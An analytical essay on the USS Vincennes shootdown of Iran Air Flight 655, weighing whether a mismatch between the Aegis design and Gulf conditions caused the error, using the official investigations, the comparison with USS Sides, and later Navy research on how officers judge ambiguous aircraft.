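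Brindel's fate gave captains some reason to take the new emphasis seriously. A captain who thinks destroying a harmless aircraft is as bad as letting an attacker through will fire once the chance that the aircraft is hostile passes 50%. If the attack on *Stark* persuades him that letting an attacker through is four times as bad as destroying a harmless aircraft, he will fire once that chance passes 20%, even if his evidence about the aircraft is the same.

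A captain might also weigh the consequences for himself. A senior defence official told the Los Angeles Times that if the Navy was going to punish captains, it should be for a case like *Stark*, not one like *Vincennes*. The official spoke after the shootdown, so the remark is not evidence of what Rogers expected. But officers in the Gulf could see that Brindel had lost his career by waiting.

The attack on *Stark* was a poor guide to the problem Rogers faced. Brindel was dealing with a military jet and misjudged what its pilot would do, whereas the crew of *Vincennes* misidentified the aircraft. The lesson that a captain should not wait for a fighter to shoot first does not help him tell whether an aircraft is a fighter. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked *Stark*, yet the order of May 1988 labelled aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy". That was understandable after a year of clashes with Iran,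 but it did not follow from the attack on *Stark*.

A closer precedent came on 18 April 1988, when the Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in retaliation for the mine that had damaged *Samuel B. Roberts*. Eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas that day, and one kept flying towards the cruiser USS *Wainwright* without answering repeated warnings. *Wainwright* fired at it and damaged it. Captains who knew of the incident had a vivid example of an aircraft that closed on a ship, did not answer warnings and was in fact a fighter, in the same waters where *Vincennes* would fight 11 weeks later. But it happened on a day of open battle, when an approaching aircraft was much more likely than usual to be hostile.

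After that battle President Reagan widened the rules of engagement again. According to Cox, American ships had previously been allowed to fire only in self-defence, and could only manoeuvre aggressively to discourage an attack on a neutral merchant ship. Now they could fire on Iranian vessels that were attacking one. Although the change did not concern aircraft, it gave captains more reason to approach Iranian gunboats, which made it more likely that a crew would have to judge an unknown aircraft during a gun battle.

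### Why the Navy sent *Vincennes*

The order reached *Vincennes* on 20 April, two days after the battle. She left a fleet exercise early, sailed from San Diego on 25 April and came under the Gulf command on 20 May. Her assignment was to coordinate air defence for the force and cover the southern Gulf. Cox reports that Rogers repeatedly asked for a more active role.

Crowe justified the deployment by the threat from Silkworm missiles, and Fogarty's findings give this explanation some support. Iran had fired ten Silkworms at Kuwait, damaging two tankers, one of them American-flagged, and had built seven more launching sites around the Strait. But Crowe wrote his explanation in August, when he was defending the deployment, and he acknowledged that the inquiry had not focused on the decision to deploy. His reasoning may or may not be what persuaded the Secretary of Defense in April.

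Admiral Trost's reasons for objecting are unknown, but other officers and officials explained their doubts that July. James Woolsey, a former undersecretary of the Navy, told the Los Angeles Times that ships like *Vincennes* were meant for the open ocean, where few bystanders are close enough to confuse the crew and the computers. Eugene Carroll, a retired rear admiral who had commanded a carrier group, called the Aegis radar and tracking system nearly useless in the Gulf. This claim is hard to accept because the system tracked Flight 655 accurately from the runway until the missiles hit.

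James Winnefeld, another retired rear admiral, thought the "commerce as usual" around a small war was a greater difficulty than the cramped space or the short time. His explanation fits the evidence better than Carroll's, because a gulf of the same size without civilian traffic would have given the crew just as little time but put no airliner at risk.

It is also unclear whether Aegis cruisers had operated inside the Gulf before. Cox says the deployment was the first time a "latest-and-greatest" Aegis cruiser had operated in the confined waters inside the Gulf. But about a month after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* quoted an unnamed officer who had recently commanded an Aegis cruiser "in the gulf".

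According to the Department of Defense report, instructors from the Navy's Aegis school briefed the crew of *Vincennes* on 11 May, while she was still in the Philippines, on lessons from operating the SPY-1 radar in the Strait of Hormuz and the Persian Gulf. Another ship must therefore already have used the radar in or near those waters, and it may have been the one the officer commanded. That ship may have stayed mainly in the Gulf of Oman, outside the Strait, which a reporter could easily have called "the gulf", or it may have passed through the Strait on short escort trips. Either would be compatible with Cox's claim if he meant that *Vincennes* was the first Aegis cruiser stationed inside the Persian Gulf. The claim is less secure if he meant that no Aegis cruiser had ever entered it before.

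The Navy therefore had some experience to pass on. As far as Fogarty describes the briefing, it covered how the radar behaved in the region but not how to recognise an airliner.

### How the crew had trained

*Vincennes* had the Navy's highest readiness rating in every category when the order came, and again when she joined the force in May. In February the crew had taken part in a four-day exercise that simulated a tanker escort, with practice against Silkworms, terrorist aircraft, small boats and swimmers. In May they did three exercises in the rules of engagement, followed by four days of training in the Gulf of Oman with the carrier group stationed there.

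Ships bound for the Gulf normally completed two further exercises designed for it, one off California and one off Hawaii. *Vincennes* missed both because it left in a hurry. Fogarty's findings do not describe what the exercises contained, so nobody can say whether they would have made a difference.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the crew's drills had included a hostile aircraft approaching through skies that also held commercial flights. If so, the Navy's training took some account of civil traffic. But the crew passed this drill by identifying an attacker. A drill in which the suspicious aircraft turned out to be an airliner would have let them practise the decision they faced on 3 July. The exercises on the rules of engagement may have included such a case, but the findings give no details.

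The unnamed Aegis captain thought the Navy's preoccupation with a world war against the Soviet Union had left sailors poorly prepared for a place where possible attackers mingled with peaceful traffic. This is one officer's opinion, but he had commanded an Aegis ship in the region and was criticising his own service.

The command told arriving crews that the commercial air traffic was "very complex but ordered" and that they should worry about any aircraft that departed from the normal pattern. The briefing did not cover particular routes or timetables. The advice was sensible for a crew that knew the pattern well. By 3 July *Vincennes* had spent about five weeks in the region, including two patrols near the Strait, and Rogers had come to believe that airliners kept to the middle of their corridors. Flight 655 was late and a few miles from the centre of its corridor, so a crew following the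 advice had reason to examine it more closely, but not to take either fact as a sign of attack.

### Earlier service off Lebanon and Libya

Aegis cruisers had worked near hostile coasts before. *Ticonderoga* spent part of her first deployment off Lebanon in 1983 and 1984. In March 1986 she led two destroyers across the boundary that Libya claimed in the Gulf of Sidra. American aircraft carriers were nearby both times, and off Libya their fighters covered the ships as they crossed.

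These deployments are evidence against the idea that Aegis was dangerous wherever land was in sight, but they are only weak evidence that it was safe. Even if each deployment had carried a 10% risk of shooting down an airliner, there would have been an 81% chance of two passing without a shootdown. They also differed from the Gulf in probably the most important way, because a carrier was close by and a commander who was unsure about an aircraft could often send a pilot to look at it.

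*Vincennes* had less help of this kind, though the carrier *Forrestal* was in the northern Gulf of Oman, outside the Strait, and American radar aircraft flew from Saudi Arabia. Former Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wrote in a memoir that Iran quoted that these aircraft gave the United States more time and more knowledge of what Iran was doing in the lower Gulf. Such aircraft can detect a contact earlier than a ship can, but their radar cannot show whether it is an airliner. To find out, the ship needed a fighter that could arrive within a few minutes.

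### The design assumptions beside the Gulf

The Gulf was easier than the open ocean in one way, because a crew there was far less likely to face more attackers than the ship could handle, the problem that had shaped most of the design. The table compares the conditions that the engineers and analysts described with those that *Vincennes* met. The design sources do not discuss the consequences of a wrong shot, so that entry is an inference from the kind of battle the system was designed for.

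| | What the designers assumed | What *Vincennes* met in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat density** | Dozens of aircraft and missiles arriving together; Farris and Hunt used a raid of 60 | Fighters alone or in pairs, groups of gunboats, and possibly Silkworms from the shore |
| **Warning time** | Many minutes for bombers that the group detected far out, but very little for missiles from submarines or just above the sea | About four and a half minutes for a 500-knot aircraft from Bandar Abbas to come within ten miles; seconds for a Silkworm |
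| **Neutral traffic** | None that the published requirements mention | 18 air routes over at least half the navigable waters, and an airport that airliners shared with fighters |
| **Supporting aircraft** | One or more carriers with about 100 aircraft each, a third of them working on air defence | A carrier outside the Strait and radar aircraft from Saudi Arabia, but no fighter overhead on 3 July |
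| **Cost of a wrong shot** | A wasted missile or the loss of a friendly military aircraft | An airliner with hundreds of people aboard |

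## What the investigations show about the mismatch

The conditions in the Gulf could have led a crew to shoot down an airliner, but that does not prove that they caused the shootdown on 3 July. *Vincennes* had operated there for about five weeks without harming an airliner. The best evidence about that morning is in the Department of Defense report. On the day of the shootdown, General Crist appointed Rear Admiral Fogarty to investigate, and Fogarty signed his findings 25 days later.

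Fogarty was not independent, because he was on Crist's staff at US Central Command, and Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who had approved the shot, commanded the Gulf force under Crist. But Fogarty's main evidence was the ship's data tapes, which recorded the engagement before anyone had a reason to defend it. The head of the Aegis office at the Navy laboratory that analysed the tapes said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with. However, the laboratory could not extract data from the display system, so the tapes do not show what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their consoles.

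### From take-off to launch

At about 6:30 that morning, the crew of *Elmer Montgomery* saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. The number soon grew to 13. At 7:12 the officer directing surface operations from Bahrain sent *Vincennes* north to investigate, and her helicopter went ahead. At 9:15 the helicopter's crew reported that a boat had fired at them. Rogers took *Vincennes* toward the boats at high speed, and both American ships were firing by the time Flight 655 took off.

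The table shows the airliner's progress alongside the gun action. The ranges and altitudes come from the ship's system and its radio calls, not from what the crew later remembered.

| Local time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | The aircraft | The gunboats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | Just off the runway | The radar detects it, and a sailor labels it "assumed enemy" | *Vincennes* has been firing for four minutes |
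| 9:48 | 44 | 2,500 | A sailor finds no matching flight in the schedule | Firing continues |
| 9:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency | The after gun fires at a second group of boats |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The crew sends its first warning on the civil distress frequency and reports an F-14 to headquarters | The forward gun jams |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 | *Vincennes* tells headquarters that she will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner | At about this time the ship turns hard at 30 knots to keep her working gun on the boats |
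| 9:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire | Firing continues |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate *Sides* sends the last warning on the civil distress frequency | Firing continues |
| 9:54 | 12, then 10 | 12,370, then 12,950 | Rogers turns the firing key and two missiles leave the ship | Firing continues until 10:03 |

The sailor supervising identification linked the airliner to a military code that probably came from an aircraft still on the ground. The ships' data link changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to another aircraft. Cox thinks this led the crew to tell Rogers the wrong aircraft's height and speed, although Fogarty found no mix-up of tracks on the link. Once the airliner was about 15 miles away, a sailor reported that it was descending when it was climbing. Crist thought such reports may have been pivotal, but Admiral Crowe doubted that they were decisive.

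The disagreement between Crist and Crowe matters for the mismatch claim. If Crowe was right, Rogers would probably have fired even with accurate reports, because the other evidence looked threatening enough. If Crist was right, the setting created the danger, but Rogers would not have fired without a mistake inside the ship.

### Which difficulties came from the setting

Fogarty listed 16 considerations behind Rogers's decision. Five of them were true of Flight 655 and would have been true of many airliners leaving Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The aircraft:

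- had left a shared airfield and was low
- was coming towards the ship
- was lower than the airliners the crew had seen before, and off the centreline of its route
- gave off no radar signal that the ship detected
- did not answer the radio.

A sixth was that no American fighter was there to look at the aircraft. Six more concerned recent clashes and warnings, an Iranian patrol aircraft that had turned towards the ship, or what an F-14 or a suicide pilot might do. The other four include things the airliner had not done: sending a military code, descending, veering towards *Montgomery* and manoeuvring to attack.

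Rogers would not have given all 16 factors the same weight, so the count is only a rough guide. Still, only four of them would have been absent if the crew had made no mistakes. The other 12 would have been present for any ordinary airliner climbing normally, and most of them depended on the location or the recent fighting there.

Because *Vincennes* had followed the gunboats almost beneath the airliner's route, the aircraft's bearing from the ship hardly changed for the first few minutes. It then shifted from 24 degrees at 28 miles to 18 degrees at 16 miles and 10 degrees at launch. On its recorded course, the airliner would have passed about three and a half miles from the ship. A crew with nothing else to do might have noticed this, though they could not have relied on it, because an attacker could still have turned in.

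The failed schedule check also came partly from the setting. A cruiser in mid-ocean seldom needs to know when an airliner took off, because the airliners it meets are already high and far from any airport. Fogarty thought that ships in the Gulf had too little current information on flights, routes and transponder codes, and that a single ship would struggle to keep it up to date with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. The dim light and the confusion over time zones, however, were problems on board that better lighting and a better timetable could have fixed.

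The Navy's wording made it harder for pilots to tell which aircraft its radio warnings addressed. According to a 1993 article by David Evans for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy told ICAO that only one call was clear enough that no other pilot could have thought it was meant for him. That call, which *Sides* made about 40 seconds before the launch, quoted the airliner's transponder code. *Vincennes* had the code in its system from the first minute and could have used it in every warning.

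A carrier group at war in the open ocean would expect daily warnings of attack. In the Gulf, the warnings of an Iranian attack concerned an airport from which airliners kept taking off. The warnings were credible. On 2 July the cruiser USS *Halsey* had warned away an Iranian F-14, and *Montgomery* had fired a warning shot at gunboats attacking a Danish ship. But the message sent to the ships on 30 June and 1 July predicted retaliation by gunboats, not fighters.

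Estimates of how long Rogers had to decide differ because they start at different moments. Fogarty counted three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers first heard of a possible threat. Crist estimated that he had under a minute for the real decision, as the aircraft came within ten miles. For most of that time Rogers was watching the gunboats, which Fogarty called the "wolf closest to the sled". His main screen showed the boats, so he relied on what his officers told him about the aircraft. A captain fighting submarines and bombers in the Atlantic would also have had to divide his attention, but not while chasing small boats beneath an air route.

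Fogarty called visual identification the only positive way to tell friendly or commercial aircraft from potentially hostile ones, and wrote that the United States did not have enough aircraft in the area to provide it continuously. This supports the explanation based on the missing carrier group more than one based on the radar.

### What the strengths of Aegis contributed

The long-range radar gave *Vincennes* about a minute's advantage over *Sides*, which had an older radar but was closer to the airport. *Vincennes* detected the airliner at about 9:47 and *Sides* at about 9:48.

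Fast reaction also helped, because it let Rogers wait. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but fired at ten, which gave him more than a minute and a half to learn more. At the airliner's final speed, the captain of a ship that took 35 seconds longer to launch would have had to decide when the airliner was nearly four miles farther away. But the crew learned nothing in the extra time that corrected their mistake.

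Accurate tracking was the one strength of Aegis that could have prevented the loss. The system recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code throughout, and an officer could have seen both on the small display at his console. Resistance to jamming and high firepower did not help with identification.

### What the investigators concluded about Aegis

Fogarty called the system's performance "excellent" and found that no maintenance or equipment problem in Aegis had contributed to the loss. Crowe agreed that the sensor data were accurate, and added that this was one of the Navy's first experiences of Aegis in battle. These judgements apply to the radar and the computers, not to everything the crew depended on.

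The internal voice circuit was meant for a handful of officers, but many other stations had joined it, and the load degraded it so much that the crew had to keep switching between two channels. Fogarty found that the crew had trouble passing information over it. Rogers learned about the aircraft mainly from what he heard, so an officer who doubted the identification had to compete with everyone else who was talking. The officer who suggested it was an airliner stood up and called out.

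Rogers had also reorganised his team for the Gulf. Because *Vincennes* was to coordinate air defence for the whole force, he moved his most experienced air defence officer to a seat beside him. A less experienced officer, who had not completed his qualification for the post, took over coordinating the ship's own air defence. Fogarty concluded that this left the new man "acting largely as a console operator". The senior officer had to keep headquarters informed by radio about both the aircraft and the gunboats, which left him less able to assess the aircraft himself. Crist thought the change had removed a double check, but he considered it a sound decision that Rogers could not have expected to fail.

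This is some of the best evidence for the version of the mismatch claim that blames procedures. The equipment was the same, but the crew had rearranged itself to do a new job. The new arrangement could still have worked, because the senior officer had a display in front of him that would have contradicted what he was telling Rogers. Crist gave him a letter of censure for not checking it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named him as Commander Lustig. Crowe thought the errors fell short of culpable conduct, and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had the censure withdrawn.

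Crowe was more critical of the displays than of the people. After he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction of the engagement in a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe thought that the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the captain and his assistants should not have to keep looking back and forth between screens. He recommended more "human engineering" to help with rapid decisions like this one. The layout would make sense if the designers had a different battle in mind, though Crowe did not say so. A commander facing a raid by dozens of missiles mainly needs to see where they all are, but on 3 July Rogers needed to know a few things about one aircraft.

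### What they recommended

Fogarty's recommendations for the equipment were modest, and none would have changed the radar or the missiles. He asked the Navy to find out why the voice circuit had degraded, to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and to look for a way to make the identification panel follow a selected target automatically.

More of his recommendations concerned people and procedures. He wanted Rogers to strengthen the post of the officer coordinating the ship's air defence and to relieve his senior adviser of radio duty. He asked the Navy for common rules for telling airliners from attackers in crowded skies, and for a study of how stress affects crews. Medical officers had told him that some of the crew might have unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles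 Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

His most drastic proposals would have changed the airliners' routes and altitudes. He wanted the United States to tell Iran that its forces would consider an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only above 25,000 feet, with exceptions for small aircraft and helicopters that announced themselves. He also wanted ICAO to revise the air routes and, until it did, to ask all flights to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing. Flight 655 had reached 13,500 feet in about seven minutes. At the same rate, it would have needed about 13 minutes to reach 25,000 feet, on a trip that normally took 30. The plan would have removed much of the ambiguity, but the airlines would have had to compensate for a weakness in the Navy's methods.

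Crist rejected the message to Iran because ICAO was already handling the matter. He also rejected Fogarty's new wording for radio warnings, which would have quoted the aircraft's transponder code, because he thought the wording his command had already revised was adequate. The second decision was questionable, since Fogarty had found that pilots could not tell which aircraft the existing warnings were for.

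ICAO's governing council debated its investigators' report in December 1988 and again in March 1989. Iran asked it to condemn the United States and recognise an international crime. According to the ICAO filing at the International Court of Justice, the council instead deplored an accident that resulted from "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". It urged governments to coordinate civil and military activity and to identify civil aircraft properly. In its resolution, the council did not specify whether the events or the errors mattered more.

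### The comparison with USS *Sides*

*Sides* had no Aegis, but the data link gave its captain, David Carlson, much the same picture that Rogers had. *Montgomery* was closer but never detected the airliner on radar, so *Sides* is the only useful comparison.

Carlson described his reasoning to Evans in interviews for the U.S. Naval Institute article. He was first told the contact was an F-14, because *Vincennes* had identified it as one. He checked its height and speed and asked whether it was giving off any radar signals. Then he had his crew point a missile radar at it, which in his experience made Iranian military aircraft turn for home, but this aircraft kept coming. He still decided it was no threat, because it was slow and climbing, it was well within reach of his own missiles, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship.

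Carlson's reasoning shows that the available data could support the right decision even with the wrong identification. He had the same altitude readings as the crew of *Vincennes*, and he could ask whether the aircraft was behaving like an attacker without knowing that it was an airliner. It is therefore too strong to say that conditions in the Gulf made the mistake unavoidable.

The comparison is much weaker as evidence against Aegis. The ships had different captains and crews as well as different equipment, and only *Vincennes* was fighting a gun battle and had the aircraft coming towards her. If the type of ship made no difference and each crew had an even chance of being right, the Aegis cruiser would still be wrong and the frigate right in one such pair out of four.

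There were also failures aboard *Sides*. According to Fogarty, the sailor aboard recognised the flight as civilian at about 9:51, some three minutes before the launch. Evans says this happened almost at the moment of firing. The sailor and a colleague said that they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. If Fogarty's timing is right, somebody could have warned *Vincennes*. In either case, the correct identification did not reach Carlson in time, although his crew had no gun battle to distract them.

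Two officers outside the ship, Carlson and Admiral Less, might have stopped the engagement, but the reputation of Aegis gave both a reason not to. When Carlson heard that Rogers meant to fire, he went through the evidence again and wondered what he had missed. He recalled thinking that Rogers, with his Aegis cruiser and intelligence team, "must know something I don't know." Less had to approve the shot, and Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis among his reasons for doing so. The Navy had wanted Aegis ships to supply a whole group with a shared picture, but Less's headquarters had no usable live data link, so he could not see that picture or check the ship's report.

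### The dispute over Captain Rogers

Carlson and Evans think the main cause was the captain, not the system. In the U.S. Naval Institute article, they trace the problem to 2 June, the second day of Rogers's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. *Vincennes* moved in close, and Rogers ordered *Sides* to take a position behind the frigate. Robert Hattan, who was about to hand over command of *Sides* to Carlson, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters agreed, released *Sides* from Rogers's control and told *Vincennes* to back off. The crew of *Sides* began calling *Vincennes* "Robocruiser".

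Their case about 3 July rests mainly on the order of events before the gun battle. The helicopter that came under fire had orders to stay at least four miles from the boats, and its pilot testified that he had gone closer, though he later denied it. Rogers then took *Vincennes* north at high speed for about half an hour. A Navy camera crew on board filmed the ship passing an Iranian boat whose crew were relaxing on deck. At 9:39 Rogers asked for permission to fire. Headquarters asked him to confirm that the boats were not leaving and was told that they were closing. *Vincennes* crossed into Iranian waters at about 9:40 and received permission at 9:41. Crowe told a House committee in July 1992 that the boats turned towards the ship at 9:42.

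If those times are right, *Vincennes* reported the boats as closing three minutes before they turned towards her. The report may have been literally true, since the distance to a boat shrinks when a faster ship is catching up with it, but headquarters would have understood it to mean that the boats were heading towards *Vincennes*. Evans writes that the time of the turn did not become public until Crowe gave it in 1992, nearly four years after the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Investigation into the downing of an Iranian airliner by the U.S.S. "Vincennes"* (1989).

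Cox, the Navy's historian, supports much of this account. He says that Rogers had earlier taken the ship 50 miles from her station before a superior overruled him, that entering Iranian waters broke standing orders, and that Less approved the gunfire without knowing where the ship was. Fogarty, however, records an order at 7:12 sending *Vincennes* north. Cox also describes film of the crew cheering and shouting as if at a football match.

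Rogers rejected the charge. He told Evans that he had gone north to bring his helicopter back under the protection of his air defences, and that his training had taught him to ask permission before firing. In another interview he said that he lost radio contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. Evans objected that the helicopter could fly away three times as fast as the ship could reach it, and that the ship's missiles already covered it. Rogers also insisted, "At no time were we in Iranian territorial waters." This is hard to believe, because Crowe conceded that the ship's own tapes recorded the crossing, and ICAO's report placed the ship well inside those waters.

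Rogers had better arguments about the boats and the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the gunboats had fired first at the helicopter and later at the ships, and that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement. The gunboats were faster than the cruiser and could have injured people on deck. Rogers also let the aircraft come ten miles closer than he had planned before firing, inside the 13-mile range of the missile he thought it might carry. A captain looking for any excuse to shoot would have fired sooner. Crowe defended him too, and denied that the ship had been trying to provoke Iranian attacks as part of a "secret war", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adm. Crowe Denies Vincennes Sought to Provoke Attacks* (1992).

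Both sides had a personal stake in the dispute. Rogers and Crowe were defending decisions they had made or endorsed. Carlson had stayed silent on the radio and was criticising a rival account of the same morning, although he admitted his share of the blame. He told Evans there had been enough information to prevent the shootdown "had it been processed properly", and that the investigators had not addressed this.

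Even if Carlson and Evans are right about Rogers, his conduct explains only part of what happened. It explains why the ship was in a gunfight beneath an air route and why her captain had little attention to spare, but not why several sailors misread an aircraft that their equipment was tracking correctly. Evans also blamed Rogers for taking a ship sent to guard against Silkworms into coastal waters to chase small boats. His conduct is therefore part of the mismatch rather than a complete alternative explanation, because it made a poor setting for the ship worse.

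The strongest evidence for blaming Rogers is that other American warships worked in the same waters for months and challenged aircraft repeatedly without shooting down an airliner, so the setting alone did not usually lead to disaster. But most of those ships also lacked Aegis, so the record cannot show how another captain would have done in *Vincennes*, or how Rogers would have done in a frigate.

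## Experiments on judging ambiguous aircraft near a coast

Only one Aegis crew faced Flight 655, so the events of 3 July cannot show how another crew would have done. Researchers can partly answer that question by putting several crews through the same situation in a simulator. The most direct test of the mismatch claim would give each crew two scenarios that differed only in setting, one in the open ocean and one near a coast. None of the experiments described here did that, so they show what mistakes officers make in coastal scenarios but not whether the same officers would make fewer in the open ocean.

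Most of this research came from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris write in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that it began because of both the attack on *Stark* and the loss of Flight 655. The programme therefore had to prevent two opposite mistakes, failing to defend against an attack and shooting down a civilian aircraft. A change that makes crews quicker to defend themselves could prevent the first but cause the second.

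### Mistakes in simulated patrols

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an early experiment that measured how well experienced officers performed with displays like those already in use at sea. Twelve active-duty officers worked in six pairs, each with a captain and a tactical action officer, in a mock-up of an Aegis combat information centre. Other Navy personnel played four of their assistants. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest and many more in the background. In these scenarios, aircraft of uncertain origin and intent approached the ship, or another ship it was protecting, and might not answer warnings.

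The researchers counted a mistake as significant if it could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The officers made an average of 14 such mistakes, apparently per scenario, or more than one every two minutes. They took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

Most of the mistakes were failures to act, such as not warning an aircraft or not defending the ship once an aircraft could hit it. These resemble the failure on *Stark* more than the one on *Vincennes*. Only two mistakes involved firing on an aircraft, both times a Mirage fighter. The researchers counted these as errors because the officers had not first identified the aircraft or had not warned it, not necessarily because they thought firing was wrong.

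No pair shot down an airliner in 24 runs, which is only slightly reassuring. Even if the chance of a pair doing so were 5% in each run, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no shootdowns in 24 runs. The officers also knew what had happened to Flight 655, which may have made them more careful with unidentified aircraft, and waiting too long in a simulator put no lives at risk.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers in early laboratory tests mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first judgement of an aircraft throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later. Others judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by what a similar aircraft had done. The crew of *Vincennes* seems to have made several of the same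 mistakes. Since experienced officers made them in a laboratory, when they were not under fire, it is harder to explain the shootdown on 3 July by an unusually poor crew.

These errors are weaker evidence for blaming the coast. Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of them to the limits of memory and attention. To notice a descent, for example, an officer had to remember an aircraft's altitude from a minute earlier and subtract the new figure, while also watching several other aircraft. A raid in the open ocean could put even more aircraft on the screen, so such errors should be at least as common there. They would usually do less harm, though, because a crew that confused two attacking bombers would probably fire at both anyway, and be right to do so. If a crew mistakes an airliner for a fighter, it may kill everyone on board.

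Hutchins and colleagues write that existing systems suited "the demands of all-out conflicts" but might not suit coastal waters. They cite a 1992 Office of Naval Technology document for this, and their own experiment included no all-out conflict for comparison.

### The cues officers weighed most

*Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher, summarises several studies of how officers decide whether an aircraft is dangerous. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence jobs on Aegis ships. The researchers identified 18 cues and weighted each by how often and how early the participants used it. Each participant typically looked at six to 13 of them.

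The table lists the six cues with the greatest weight, in order, and applies them to Flight 655.

| Cue | What the crew of *Vincennes* had | What was true of Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An Iranian airfield | It had left an airfield that airliners shared with fighters |
| IFF mode | A military reply | It was sending a civilian code |
| Intelligence reports | Warnings of an attack, and news of F-14s at Bandar Abbas | None of them concerned this flight |
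| Altitude | Low, and later a report that it was descending | It was low but climbing steadily |
| Nearness to an air route | A few miles off the centreline | It was inside its corridor |
| Radar signals | None detected | Its weather radar was hard to pick up from the ship |

Each of the six cues either looked threatening to the crew or failed to reassure them. Only the military reply and the report of a descent came from mistakes on board.

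An aircraft's origin carried the most weight, although near Bandar Abbas it did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner. If officers in 1988 weighed the cues the same way, they relied most on one that was much less informative there. But the researchers collected these weights about a decade after the shootdown, so the high ranking of air routes, for example, may reflect what the Navy had learned from it.

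Liebhaber and Feher also studied what officers did when cues conflicted. Officers seemed to guess the type of aircraft first, then check the cues against a set of expectations for that type, which the researchers called a template. When a cue did not fit, participants offered an explanation in about 36% of cases, either another cause for the reading or a guess at the pilot's intent. The researchers found no sign that anyone switched templates.

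This could explain why nobody on *Vincennes* corrected the report that the aircraft was an F-14, although the ship's system showed it climbing and with a civilian code. An officer who already believes he is watching a fighter can usually think of a reason for it to climb. But choosing the wrong template does not have to lead to a mistaken decision to fire. Captain Carlson of *Sides* had also been told that the aircraft was an F-14, but judged it harmless from its behaviour.

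An officer could recognise an aircraft as an airliner and still see it as threatening. Participants gave higher threat ratings to aircraft that did not match the template, and one unexpected reading on an important cue often changed the rating. Flight 655 was late and off the centreline. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to a rating on a seven-point scale, while 500 knots added 1.8. An Airbus cruises at a little under 500 knots, so an airliner's normal speed could raise its threat rating, at least if the officer gave little weight to its altitude.

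The researchers turned these findings into a computer model and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The significance level they report is consistent with a comparison of about ten aircraft. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The model was designed to rate aircraft as officers do, so even a close match would not show that the ratings were correct.

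### Judging by resemblance

Earlier work on real incidents had also found that officers judge aircraft by their resemblance to something familiar. According to Hutchins and colleagues, researchers studied 14 incidents involving Aegis cruisers and identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was happening. Officers made 87% of those judgements by matching events to something they knew, and the rest by building a story to explain the facts. When they chose what to do, they compared two or more options only 5% of the time.

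If officers judge a new contact by its resemblance to past ones, a crew that has practised mostly against attackers will have many attacks to compare it with and few harmless aircraft that merely looked suspicious. Open-ocean training could plausibly cause mistakes near a coast in this way. The finding therefore supports the claim that mistakes came from a mismatch between training and coastal conditions, but it doesn't prove it. The study of incidents did not compare crews with different training, and the crew of *Vincennes* had watched airliners in the Gulf for weeks.

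### A display to prevent the errors

The TADMUS researchers designed displays to help officers remember information and deal with conflicting evidence. One graphed an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so an officer could see a climb without doing arithmetic. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, and the assumptions needed to accept that assessment.

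Morrison and colleagues tested the displays with eight experienced teams, again focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team did two scenarios with its usual equipment alone and two with the new displays added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast in which many aircraft and ships appeared in a short time, a significant number of them highly ambiguous.

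At set moments the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five experts. Teams with the new displays picked out significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not at the end. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat. They issued warnings and pointed fire control radars about as often as teams did without the displays. Some of the Navy's experts thought the frequency of these actions was a poor measure of performance, because near a coast a captain may be right to avoid provoking an aircraft.

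These results show better attention and quicker defence, which would have helped *Stark*. They are much less relevant to Flight 655, because the crew of *Vincennes* knew that the aircraft deserved attention but misidentified it. Officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but the published results do not include a count of such attacks. The altitude graph might well have exposed the false report of a descent, which is a good reason to want it on a ship. However, the aircraft's origin and its pilot's failure to answer the radio would still have been grounds for suspicion.

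The evidence is also thin. One reported result is that teams with the new displays exchanged sensor data by voice less often, but the statistical test seems to treat the eight teams as 16 independent cases. With only eight, the same test value would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The researchers were also testing a system that their own programme had designed.

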